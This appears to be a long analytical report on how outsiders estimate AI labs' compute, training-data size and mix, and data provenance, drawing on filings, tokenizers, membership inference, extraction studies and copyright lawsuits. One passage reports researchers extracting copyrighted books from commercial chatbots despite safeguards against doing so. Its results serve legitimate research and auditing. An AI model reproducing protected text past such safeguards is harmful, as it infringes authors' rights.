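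A supplier's financial reports can sometimes put an upper limit on a customer's spending without naming the customer. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reported that two customers provided 45 and 20 percent of its revenue in early 2026 and that no other customer exceeded 10 percent. Epoch AI concluded that the two were almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta, which had signed a $14.2 billion contract with CoreWeave, was therefore paying at most about $800 million a year then, a third of the contract's eventual annual rate.

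### Dividing research from deployment

Financial accounts normally separate the cost of serving customers from the cost of research and development. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published this split for compute when they listed their shares in January 2026. Epoch AI compared them with Anthropic, using press reports about Anthropic from before the S-1.

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Deployment compute | R&D share |
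|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The Chinese companies' high R&D shares mostly reflect how little they sold. Z.ai's revenue for the period was $27 million, less than a sixth of what it spent on R&D compute. Epoch AI derived Anthropic's deployment figure from a reported gross margin of 40 percent on revenue of $4.5 billion, which leaves $2.7 billion of costs. If any of those costs were not for compute, the true deployment figure was lower.

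Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to R&D, and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers. The share spent on serving customers was about 40 percent in 2025. A fall would be surprising while revenue was growing very fast, but research spending may have grown even faster. The two figures may also follow different accounting rules.

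R&D took more than half of OpenAI's compute in 2024, and Epoch AI has estimated that most of that went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. A rough calculation supports this estimate. OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing that year, so R&D accounted for at least $3.4 billion. At $2 per chip-hour, the largest run in Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5 (100,000 H100s for 165 days) would have cost about $790 million, or 23 percent of the R&D minimum. OpenAI's other final runs around then were probably much smaller, and part of the GPT-4.5 run may have fallen in 2025.

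The split between research and deployment compute matters for explaining why AI research has sped up. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's research had accelerated and attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI doing some of the work. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI's share falls below 50 percent after accounting for the extra R&D compute that Anthropic would have had reason to buy. In one version of the argument, progress is proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times R&D compute to the power 0.45, so doubling compute alone speeds up progress by about 37 percent. Outsiders could test this explanation much better if Anthropic published its R&D compute for each year.

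*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published voluntarily in September 2026, gives a finer breakdown than securities law requires. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work used about 6 percent of R&D compute in one week of July, and research carried out by AI used about 12 percent. Converting these percentages to amounts of compute requires the R&D total for the same week. That week could also be unrepresentative, since one large training run can change the shares of all other work.

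### From a company's bill to a training run

Financial filings and power figures describe a whole company. To get from Anthropic's third-quarter bill to the compute of its final training runs, an analyst would need four more numbers. Plausible ranges would be $1.50 to $4.50 an hour for each H100-equivalent, 60 to 70 percent of spending for R&D, 10 to 23 percent of R&D for final runs (Denain and Wu's range), and 30 to 50 percent utilization. The lowest combination is:

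($9.863 billion / $4.50) × 3,600 seconds × 0.60 × 0.10 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.30 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The highest combination gives 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 13 times as much. The realistic range is narrower, because all four assumptions are unlikely to be at their extremes together. Even an exact figure would only give the total for all final training runs in that quarter. Anthropic sells several models at once, and a run can begin in one quarter and end in the next, so estimates of single runs from chips or parameters are usually better, even though their inputs are often poor.

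The company-wide figures are more useful as an upper limit on the size of any one training run. If a rumored run would have needed more chips than the developer had, the rumor is wrong. The figures also show how fast a developer could grow its next runs, but not whether it chose to.

### Data centers seen from outside

Satellite images provide evidence that does not depend on a developer's cooperation. Analysts can date the construction of each building and count the cooling units on and around it. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so cooling capacity limits how much power the chips can draw. Analysts can then convert the power to H100-equivalents as before.

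The images are especially useful for estimating when capacity was added. SpaceX reported that its two Colossus sites had 1.0 gigawatt of capacity at the end of March 2026, but gave no figure for the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated from satellite images that Colossus 2 had only its first 110,000 chips in January. The second group would have added 278,000 H100-equivalents, so dating it a few months too early could have raised the estimate of SpaceXAI's total by almost half.

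Satellite images can't show who is using the chips. Colossus 1 would have looked the same before and after Anthropic rented it in May 2026. The user is clearer at the Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which Amazon reportedly built for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that the campus held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100s. Another Amazon site in Mississippi has about 200,000 H100-equivalents, but the evidence that Anthropic is its only user is weaker. The two sites account for roughly half of Anthropic's estimated total compute. The rest is in data centers that cloud companies may share among many customers, where satellite images are of little help.

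Building and air-quality permits can show a site's planned size, electrical equipment or generators before construction finishes. They record what a company may install, which can be more or less than what it runs. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, published aerial photographs of 35 gas turbines at xAI's Memphis site, but the county's permit that July covered 15. Permitted capacity can also overstate a site's power use, because it includes backup generators that seldom run.

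Financing documents can also be used to estimate planned data center capacity. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's planned data centers. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the typical up-front cost given in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, that would pay for about 1.3 gigawatts. This estimate assumes that the debt covers the full up-front cost, including chips. If other funding covers part of it, the planned capacity could be larger.

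### Tokens served and energy per query

Developers occasionally publish how much their models are used. Google said in October 2025 that it was processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across its products. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, this would take 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP a month if the average model had 10 billion active parameters and 2.6 × 10²⁶ if it had 100 billion. Google did not publish the parameter counts, how the tokens were divided among its models, or how many were input and how many were output. Output tokens need far more chip time because a model generates them one after another.

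Energy figures can be used without a parameter count, but they cover only part of the service. In August 2025 Google reported that the median text prompt in its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines. The median does not show the consumption of the prompts that use the most energy, which can account for much of the total, and the figure excludes images, video and training.

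OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours, without explaining what this covered. ChatGPT was reportedly handling 2.5 billion prompts a day that summer. Multiplying the two gives an average of 35 megawatts, about 6 percent of the 600 megawatts OpenAI had at the end of 2024, before it tripled its capacity. Research, business customers, image generation and chips kept in reserve for busy hours account for part of the gap. Altman's average may also have been too low. Without a breakdown from OpenAI, outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

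## Estimating the size and mix of training data

Outsiders cannot observe a training dataset the way they can photograph a data center or read about computing costs in a financial filing, so they have to rely on what the developer publishes or work backwards from other estimates. Developers of open models usually publish a dataset size, but the figure can mean several different things.

### What a dataset size can mean

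For Olmo 3, the pool of text, the training mix and the tokens processed differed in size by a factor of up to 1.7. The figures in *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, differ by a larger factor, and a reader could take several of them for the size of the dataset.

| Quantity in K2-Horizon | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Web text that the team sorted by quality | 6.75 trillion |
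| Part of that text in the top two quality tiers | 1.90 trillion |
| Public datasets ready for mixing, without the multilingual ones | 9.43 trillion |
| Multilingual text ready for mixing | 1.86 trillion |
| Tokens the largest model processed in pretraining | 15.1 trillion |
| Tokens each of four smaller models processed in pretraining | 22 trillion |
| Tokens the largest model processed in mid-training | 1.9 trillion |

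The figures for text ready for mixing show how much text was available, not how much the models trained on. Multilingual text made up roughly 7 percent of the training mix, or about 1.5 trillion of 22 trillion tokens, so the models trained on the average multilingual document less than once. For Olmo 3's code, the amount available would have understated the amount used, because the model trained on each piece about three times.

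The size of a token also depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A tokenizer that produces longer tokens will count fewer of them in the same text. *Motif 3* (2026), from the Korean company Motif Technologies, reports pretraining on about 12.5 trillion tokens, counted with the company's own tokenizer. Tests on sample text suggest that every other tokenizer tested would have counted more than 15 trillion. The reported token count for K2-Horizon's largest model is 21 percent higher than Motif 3's, but the difference might disappear if both were counted with the same tokenizer.

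The two datasets also overlap. About 70 percent of Motif 3's data came from Nemotron, Nvidia's public collection of training data, and K2-Horizon used several parts of the same collection. Adding the two dataset sizes would count many documents twice.

Images, audio and video have no common unit. A developer can count images, hours of video or tokens, and the number of tokens depends on the model's design. Many models cut an image into small squares and treat each square as a token. With 16-by-16-pixel squares, a 224-by-224-pixel image becomes 196 tokens, and the same image at twice the width and height becomes 784. The EU's template for public summaries asks only for a broad size range for each modality.

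Synthetic data makes even the number of distinct tokens less informative. The K2-Horizon team collected about 250 million mathematics problems and had other models write solutions, study guides and dialogues based on them. This produced about 3.3 trillion tokens, or roughly 13,000 per problem. The text may contain little word-for-word repetition, but it all covers the same 250 million problems. A program had generated more than 80 percent of those problems from templates or similar procedures.

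During reinforcement learning, a model generates much of its own training data, so nobody can state the size of that data before the run. Some of the data also reaches the final model indirectly, through other models. K2-Horizon's largest model combines the weights of five experts, each trained in a different field, and Motif 3 learned from seven specialist models. The headline figures of 15.1 and 12.5 trillion tokens cover only pretraining, so they exclude this data.

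The boundary between pretraining and post-training is becoming less clear. *It's All Training* (2026) presents small models, trained in a single stage on only synthetic text, that could follow instructions without post-training. Their pretraining data therefore includes the kind of material that most developers would count separately.

### Working backwards from compute

If a developer publishes no dataset size, analysts can rearrange the usual shortcut for training compute:

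tokens processed ≈ training compute / (6 × active parameters)

Suppose an analyst estimates that a model took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and has 200 billion active parameters:

(5 × 10²⁵) / (6 × 2 × 10¹¹) ≈ 4.2 × 10¹³, or about 42 trillion tokens

If each input could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, the true number could be from about 5 trillion to 375 trillion tokens. Epoch AI gives a factor of 3 as the margin for its most reliable estimates, and few estimates for closed models are that good. The extremes are unlikely, since both inputs would have to be wrong by the full amount in opposite directions. If the errors are independent and each factor of 3 is a 90 percent range, the combined 90 percent range is about 9 to 200 trillion. That is still too wide to be much use, since it runs from less than Motif 3 used to more than five times the 36 trillion tokens Alibaba reported for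 Qwen3.

The method is much more accurate when developers publish chip-hours and active parameters. The chip-hours published for DeepSeek-V3 imply 13 to 21 trillion tokens at normal utilization, and DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion. But developers that publish these inputs usually publish the token count too, so analysts seldom need the estimate.

Using the total parameter count of a mixture-of-experts model would make the estimated token count far too low. For Motif 3, it would give about half a trillion tokens instead of 12.5 trillion.

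The calculation also treats all compute as pretraining compute. If a quarter of the 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the example went to reinforcement learning, the model processed only about 31 trillion tokens in pretraining. An estimate based on chip-hours also counts work that the developer discarded. K2-Horizon's team returned its largest model to an earlier saved version 40 times during pretraining, usually after a sudden jump in the error, and then repeated the lost steps.

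Some compute estimates rely on a guess about the amount of training data. The forecast for Claude Mythos 5 assumed that Anthropic had used about the ideal amount of data for the model's size, so using the forecast to estimate the data would only recover that assumption. The assumption can be badly wrong. *It's All Training* calls 20 tokens per parameter the "canonical" ratio, but K2-Horizon's 3.7-billion-parameter model processed about 5,800 tokens per parameter. Developers have good reason to exceed the ratio because a small model with extra training is cheaper to run than a larger one of similar quality.

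### What a tokenizer reveals about the mix

Developers often publish the tokenizers of closed models so customers can predict their bills. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu et al., 2024) showed that a tokenizer also contains detailed information about the text used to build it.

Most developers build tokenizers with byte-pair encoding. The procedure first splits a sample of text into words and the words into single bytes. It then finds the most frequent pair of neighboring pieces, merges that pair into a new token everywhere in the sample, and counts again. For example, one step might merge "t" and "h" into "th", and a later step might merge "th" and "e" into "the". The process continues until the vocabulary reaches the planned size, often 100,000 tokens or more.

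The finished tokenizer lists its merges in order, and each merge must have joined the most frequent pair at that step. GPT-4o's 52nd merge joined a semicolon to a line break, which is common in code and rare in ordinary prose.

An invented example shows how the order limits the possible mixes. Suppose that pair A occurs 30 times per kilobyte of English and 5 times per kilobyte of code, while pair B occurs 10 times in English and 25 times in code. If x is the share of code in the sample, the average counts per kilobyte are:

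pair A: 30 × (1 − x) + 5x = 30 − 25x

pair B: 10 × (1 − x) + 25x = 10 + 15x

If the tokenizer merged B before A, then 10 + 15x must be at least 30 − 25x, so code made up at least half of the sample. Other merges set upper limits, and thousands of merges together narrow the possible share to a small range. Hayase and colleagues count the pairs in sample text for each category, then use linear programming, a standard optimization method, to find the shares that best fit the full list of merges. The method allows small violations of these limits because the sample text never matches the original data exactly.

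To test the method, they built tokenizers from known data mixes and tried to recover each category's share. The table converts their results into the typical error in that share.

| Test | Typical error | Error from random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 natural languages | 0.015 percentage points | 12 points |
| 10 programming languages | 0.07 points | 12 points |
| 5 kinds of English text, such as books and web pages | 1.3 points | 20 points |
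| 10 natural languages, with sample text from a different source | 1.7 points | 12 points |

The last row is probably the best guide to commercial tokenizers, because outsiders never have samples of a developer's actual data and so always face some mismatch. In that test, the tokenizers were trained on web pages but the sample text came from Wikipedia, and the error grew about a hundredfold. Estimates for languages and code are still useful with an error of one or two points. Estimates for books or web pages are less reliable, because different kinds of English text have more similar vocabularies.

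For GPT-2, whose developers had filtered the data to English only, the method estimated 99.1 percent English. It estimated that GPT-3.5's tokenizer was trained on 63 percent code and only 3 percent non-English text, while GPT-4o's was trained on 39 percent non-English text. For the tokenizer of the first two Claude generations, the estimated training data was 58 percent code, 39 percent English and 4 percent other languages. Anthropic had published very little about that data. These are shares of bytes, so they are not directly comparable with shares of tokens or documents.

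Later researchers have used tokenizers to study narrower questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, found that more than 40 percent of the longer Chinese tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary referred to pornography or online gambling. They used the position of one performer's name in the vocabulary to estimate that pages related to that name made up about 0.5 percent of the Chinese training data. They tested the link between a token's position and its frequency on public datasets, but only OpenAI could check the estimate for GPT-4o.

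Tong, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, tested whether the sample used to train a tokenizer had included a particular dataset. Their best method scored 0.771 on a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is far from proof in any single case. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, improved on this by focusing on rare tokens. A rare string may enter the vocabulary only because one dataset used it often, whereas common words enter whatever the data. They argue that the order of the merges, which reveals the broad mix, adds little information about individual datasets.

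### When the tokenizer's data differ from the model's

All these methods describe the text used to build the tokenizer, which can differ greatly from the text used to train the model. Tong and colleagues regard the tokenizer's text as typically representative of the model's, and developers have some reason to keep the two similar, since a mismatched tokenizer splits the model's text inefficiently.

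For the first Llama model, Hayase and colleagues estimated that 23 percent of the tokenizer's training data was books and 11 percent was web pages. Meta reported that the model's training data was 4.5 percent books and 82 percent web pages. The method's typical error on English text is much too small to explain the difference, and Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mix.

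K2-Horizon is a clearer case because its developers published the mix for both the tokenizer's sample and the model's training data. About 24 percent of the tokenizer's sample was Arabic, a share the team chose so that the tokenizer would handle Arabic well. All 17 languages other than English together made up only about 7 percent of the model's training data. An outsider with only the tokenizer would have greatly overestimated the amount of Arabic in that data.

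A tokenizer and its model can be trained on different mixes of languages. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes a tokenizer whose training mix gave the largest shares to the languages with the least data in the model's training set.

Tokens that a model rarely or never saw in training can indicate a mismatch between the data used to build the tokenizer and the data used to train the model. *From Where Words Come* (2026) examined such under-trained tokens in three coding models. In StarCoder2, 44 percent of these tokens were variable names or parts of variable names, which the paper attributes to the tokenizer fitting a few large code repositories too closely. GPT-4o's Chinese tokens may have a similar explanation. The model could repeat only 54 percent of the polluted tokens correctly, compared with 96 percent of normal Chinese ones.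 Zhang and colleagues suggest that the polluted text was in the pretraining data but not in later stages. Alternatively, OpenAI may have removed much of it after building the tokenizer, in which case the model's training data was cleaner than the vocabulary suggests.

Developers also reuse tokenizers. GPT-4 used GPT-3.5's tokenizer. GPT-5 used the vocabulary introduced with GPT-4o, so that vocabulary contains no information about data that OpenAI added between the two releases. Meta copied the first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokenizer from GPT-3.5's, so those merges reflect OpenAI's data rather than Meta's. Anthropic stopped publishing its tokenizer with Claude 3, so the method can't be used on its later models.

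*Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes an alternative called Data Proportion Detection, which does not need a tokenizer. Researchers have the model generate a large amount of text, measure the share of each category, and convert those shares into an estimate of the training mix. This examines the model itself, but post-training changes what a chat model writes, and outsiders usually cannot access the base model of a closed system.

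The data mix may change during training. Motif 3's training began with 19 datasets and expanded to 57, while the balance between categories shifted. A single estimate of the mix would be an average that might not match any stage of the run.

### Modalities and synthetic data in frontier models

There is almost no public information about the balance of modalities in the training data of leading closed models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI met none of the indicators on the finished dataset in the 2025 Index by Wan and colleagues, including the one on size by modality. A product's features can show that a modality was included but not its share. A model that can interpret photographs must have learned from some images, but they could have been 2 percent of its training tokens or 40 percent. A text tokenizer does not help because its merges come only from text, and an estimate from compute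 gives only a total for all modalities.

Outsiders do not know the share of synthetic data in these models either, but open models show how large it can be. K2-Horizon reports that about 10 trillion of its 22 trillion pretraining tokens are synthetic. This may be an undercount, because the 10 trillion seems to cover only its purpose-built synthetic categories and its instruction data. Its web category also includes pages from Nemotron that other models had rephrased, translated or turned into questions and answers. About three quarters of the Nemotron web tokens that the team kept were synthetic in this sense. Much of what a developer calls web data may therefore have been written by a model, and the same could be true of Motif 3, which relied on Nemotron even more heavily.

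As of early 2026, Stanford HAI had found no definitive evidence that synthetic data could fully make up for a shortage of real data in pretraining, although mixing the two could speed up training five- to tenfold. K2-Horizon is consistent with this, since it still used trillions of tokens of human-written text. Its example makes it plausible that nearly half of a closed model's training data is synthetic, but a much smaller share is also plausible.

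The amount of synthetic data can be a poor guide to its effect. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia generated questions and answers modeled on the training portions of many public datasets. Adding them to a continued pretraining run of only 100 billion tokens raised the score on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, from 30.8 to 41.9. Someone who knew only the total size of the pretraining data could not have predicted this gain.

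Better estimates of compute would not settle most of these questions. Suppose outsiders learned a closed model's exact compute and active parameter count, and calculated that it had processed 42 trillion tokens in training. They still would not know whether the developer had used 42 trillion distinct tokens once each or 10.5 trillion tokens four times. They also would not know whether people or other models had written the text, or how much the developer had filtered out beforehand. No current outside method can reliably recover these facts for a closed model.

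## Tracing where training data came from

A full account of where a dataset came from includes the sources the developer used, how it acquired the material, any license or other consent for that use, and what it filtered out before training. Developers of closed models usually offer a phrase such as "publicly available web data", which provides none of these details.

The phrase hardly narrows down the sources. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) reports that C4, a cleaned web dataset drawn from a single month's crawl, covers 15.9 million web domains. Naming Common Crawl is only slightly more informative because, as Islam and Zaman point out, it doesn't show which pages the developer selected or how the developer processed them. The Olmo 3 team kept only about 4 percent of the documents in its Common Crawl snapshots.

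"Publicly available" can also describe pirated material. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) study Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated by torrent, in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. Anyone could download Books3, so a developer that trained on it could truthfully call it publicly available. And a website that lets people read its pages has not necessarily agreed to let a company train on them.

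### Audits of public datasets

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine learning and legal researchers, has tried to answer these questions for datasets that anyone can inspect. Its first audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), traced 1,858 datasets in 44 popular collections used for fine-tuning. Annotators followed each dataset back to its creators and looked for a license on the data itself, since the license in a code repository may cover only the code. If a dataset had several licenses, they applied the strictest terms.

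More than 70 percent of the datasets had no license specified on GitHub and Hugging Face, the main sites for sharing them. Tracing the datasets by hand cut that share to 30 percent. The licenses Hugging Face did show were wrong about permitted use 66 percent of the time, often because they were more permissive than the creators had intended. People repackage datasets repeatedly, and a developer who downloads the latest package sees only its label. Even a correct label records only what the dataset's creators claimed, and they may have had no right to license text they scraped from elsewhere.

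The initiative later extended its work to nearly 4,000 public datasets of text, speech and video. Fewer than a third had restrictive licenses, but more than 80 percent of the source content in widely used datasets carried restrictions on commercial use. Since 2019, web crawls, synthetic data and social media sites such as YouTube had overtaken all other sources for speech and video. The datasets covered a growing number of languages and countries, but the data had hardly become more evenly spread among those languages and countries since 2013.

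The initiative's *Consent in Crisis* examined the source websites of three public web datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. The sample of about 14,000 domains included the largest contributors to each dataset and 10,000 chosen at random. Longpre and colleagues used archived copies to track each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from 2016 to April 2024.

| Share of tokens from sites that fully block at least one AI-related crawler | Mid-2023 | April 2024 |
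|---|---|---|
| All three datasets | about 1% | 5–7% |
| Largest sites | under 3% | 20–33% |
| News sites among the largest | 3% | nearly 45% |

Terms of service were even stricter, restricting the use of 45 to 55 percent of the tokens, and they often contradicted the same sites' crawler rules. Sites also blocked some companies' crawlers more than others. Among C4's largest sites, those that blocked OpenAI's crawlers supplied 26 percent of the tokens, while those that blocked Meta's supplied 4 percent.

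The pages in C4 date from April 2019, before most of the restrictions existed, so these figures do not show that developers ignored anyone's wishes. Longpre and colleagues take no position on whether a site that had not yet objected had consented. Anyone judging consent would need to know when the developer collected each page and with which crawler, and developers of closed models publish neither.

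The initiative's methods don't work on private datasets, because every audit starts from a public list. Annotators need a dataset's name to look up its license, or a list of domains to check their robots.txt files. The audits still give some information about closed models, which probably use much of the same web text, but they cannot show which parts a given company kept or what it added.

The share of model use that such audits can cover is also shrinking. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analyzed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face. Models with available training data fell from 79.3 percent of downloads in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025, probably in part because people now download different kinds of models. Earlier, most downloads were of small models that classify text or images or convert them into numbers for search, and their developers had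 less to hide.

### Membership inference

If a developer won't say what was in the training data, outsiders can try to infer it from the model. A membership inference test estimates whether a model trained on a particular document. Most tests check whether the model predicts the document's words unusually well. Researchers score them by AUC, the probability that the test ranks a random training document above a random document from outside the training data, so guessing scores 0.5.

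Several early papers reported scores of around 0.8, but their experiments were seriously flawed because they compared old text with new text. To measure accuracy, researchers need documents that they know the model did not train on, and the easy way to get them is to take text written after the model's data cutoff. WikiMIA, a popular test set, compares Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles from after the start of 2023. The two groups differ in vocabulary and subject, so a program can tell them apart without knowing anything about the model. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple word-counting program that correctly identified 94.7 percent of the older articles while mislabeling 5 percent of the newer ones, far better than the best membership test on the same articles.

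The problem extended beyond Wikipedia. *Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* (2024) examined six test sets that researchers had assembled after a model's release, and found strong differences between the two groups of documents in all of them. Careful matching may not fix this. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that two groups can look alike on average while their most unusual documents remain easy to tell apart.

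Two later studies avoided the flaw. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models of up to 1 billion parameters on random parts of one dataset, so they knew which documents each model had been trained on. This let them run one of the strongest known tests, which compares the target model with 128 similar models. Wang and colleagues used open models whose developers had published the order of the training data. They took a version saved partway through training and compared documents already used in training with documents not yet used. Because the developers had shuffled the data, the two groups were otherwise alike.

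| Test | Models | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier papers that relied on date cutoffs | Various | about 0.8, unsound |
| Hayes and colleagues, normal training | 10 million to 1 billion parameters | 0.55–0.70 |
| Hayes and colleagues, half the data seen twice | 44 million parameters | 0.74 |
| Wang and colleagues, six published tests | 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters | 0.49–0.51 |

The scores from Hayes and colleagues are better than chance, but outsiders could not repeat the test on a commercial model because they would have to train many comparable models on similar data. The six tests that need less computing power were more practical but did no better than chance.

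The most encouraging result in *CheckMIABench* was on the smallest model, where one test caught 2.5 percent of the training documents while wrongly flagging 1 percent of other documents. If half the documents tested were in the training data, about 29 percent of those flagged would be false alarms, and the test would miss nearly all the training documents. This small advantage mostly disappeared on larger models.

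*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons for such weak results. Developers train on enormous datasets and often show the model each document only once, so each one leaves little trace. Documents outside the training data also often share long phrases with documents inside it, which makes it unclear what counts as being in the training data.

A more accurate test might still not persuade a court. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that an accuser has to show how often the test would wrongly indicate that a model was trained on a document. That requires knowing how the same model would have behaved without the document, and nobody outside the company can retrain it to find out. Comparing a published article with its unpublished drafts doesn't solve the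 problem either, because other pages quote and discuss the article once it is public, and the model may have learned from those.

Publishers who plan ahead can run a sound test of whether a model was trained on their work. Suppose a news site adds a random nine-digit number to each article before publishing it, and later checks how much probability a model assigns to the real number compared with the alternatives. If the model was not trained on the article, the real number is no more likely than any other to rank highest. Its chance of ranking in the top ten out of a billion is one in 100 million, so that result would be very strong evidence that the model was trained on the article. Zhang and colleagues also endorse hidden watermarks, which work on a similar principle. Neither method helps an author whose book was already in circulation.

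### Extraction

The other sound kind of evidence in Zhang and colleagues' paper is extraction, in which the model reproduces a passage from its training data that is long enough to rule out coincidence. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) puts the usual minimum at 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3. They counted a 50-token passage as extractable if the model, given the text just before it, had at least a 1-in-1,000 chance of reproducing it exactly. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few books almost completely, including *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel. In books published after Llama's data cutoff, they found no extractable passages except copyright notices and popular quotations, so false alarms seem to be rare.

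Extraction has also revealed training texts that developers had not disclosed. Cooper and colleagues conclude that early DeepSeek, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models were trained on at least parts of some books that are also in Books3. Extraction could not show whether the developers got the text from Books3 itself, another pirated copy or long excerpts on websites.

In 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered long passages of books from four commercial chatbots, despite safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They obtained nearly all of two books still in copyright from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They recovered 95.8 percent of the first *Harry Potter* novel from Claude, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so these figures cannot be used to rank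 them. Most attempts on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10 percent or less of the text.

An author who finds a low figure has learned very little about whether the book was in the training data. *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, is in Books3, a collection that Meta is known to have trained Llama models on. Yet Cooper and colleagues could extract less than 0.4 percent of the novel from any of the models they tested. On average, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6 percent of the passages in Books3, so extraction normally fails even for a book that the model certainly trained on.

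A model that completes a passage word for word may not have been trained on that passage, though success on this test misleads less often than failure. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, found passages that a model could complete verbatim, deleted them from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete about 40 percent of them. Some had near-copies elsewhere in the data, and others followed an obvious pattern, such as counting. When the team also deleted partial matches, the share fell to about 1 percent. In the main experiment, the model had to supply only 25 tokens, half the usual minimum. Many memorized passages are also boilerplate. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the experiment on a small OLMo model, found that software licenses were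 especially common among them.

The minimum length matters because people want to use this evidence in court. Cooper wrote the 2026 note after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that commercial models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of some books after further training on other books. Its headline measure counted matches as short as five words and pooled them from 100 attempts at each excerpt. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages, and Cooper argues that a capable model could produce many such matches just by following the summary.

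Cooper helped develop rival measures, but the paper's own results support the objection. A version of GPT-4o further trained on synthetic stories instead of real books scored 19.4 percent on *The Handmaid's Tale*, even though the paper describes extraction in that experiment as near zero. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine. Nobody has checked the rest by repeating the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained.

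### What lawsuits have revealed

Courts can order a company to hand over documents and its employees to testify, so lawsuits have produced the most specific public facts about how developers acquired their data.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a group of authors sued over the books used to train Claude. Judge William Alsup wrote in his June 2025 order that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. It downloaded Books3 in early 2021, at least five million copies from Library Genesis (LibGen) later that year, and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror in 2022. The company later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. Anthropic had not mentioned any of this in its published descriptions of its models.

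Alsup ruled that fair use, an exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission, covered training on the books and scanning the purchased ones, but not building a permanent library from pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works. The settlement also produced a searchable list of titles, which is more detailed than anything a leading closed developer has volunteered about its books. But the list covers works that Anthropic downloaded, and the company kept some books it had decided not to train on, according to Alsup's order. The list also omits duplicates and books not registered for US copyright in time.

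*Kadrey v. Meta* shows how a vague description of training data can hide a change of source. Meta's paper on the first Llama model named Books3, which gave authors a basis to sue. For Llama 3.1, the company stated only that the data came from publicly available sources. Between the two releases, according to Judge Vince Chhabria's June 2025 order, Meta discussed licensing books from publishers, gave up, and used the pirate library LibGen instead after the question went to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. It later downloaded more books by torrent from Anna's Archive, another pirate library.

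Chhabria ruled for Meta, partly because the authors presented too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. Their own expert could not get Llama to reproduce more than 50 words of any of their books. This fits the extraction results for *Sandman Slim*, which was written by Kadrey, the lead plaintiff. Court records had established that the books were in Meta's datasets, which no test of the model's outputs could have done.

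A German court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a music rights society. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the court held that both the text a model has memorized and the text it outputs can be infringing copies. The ruling was under appeal when they wrote.

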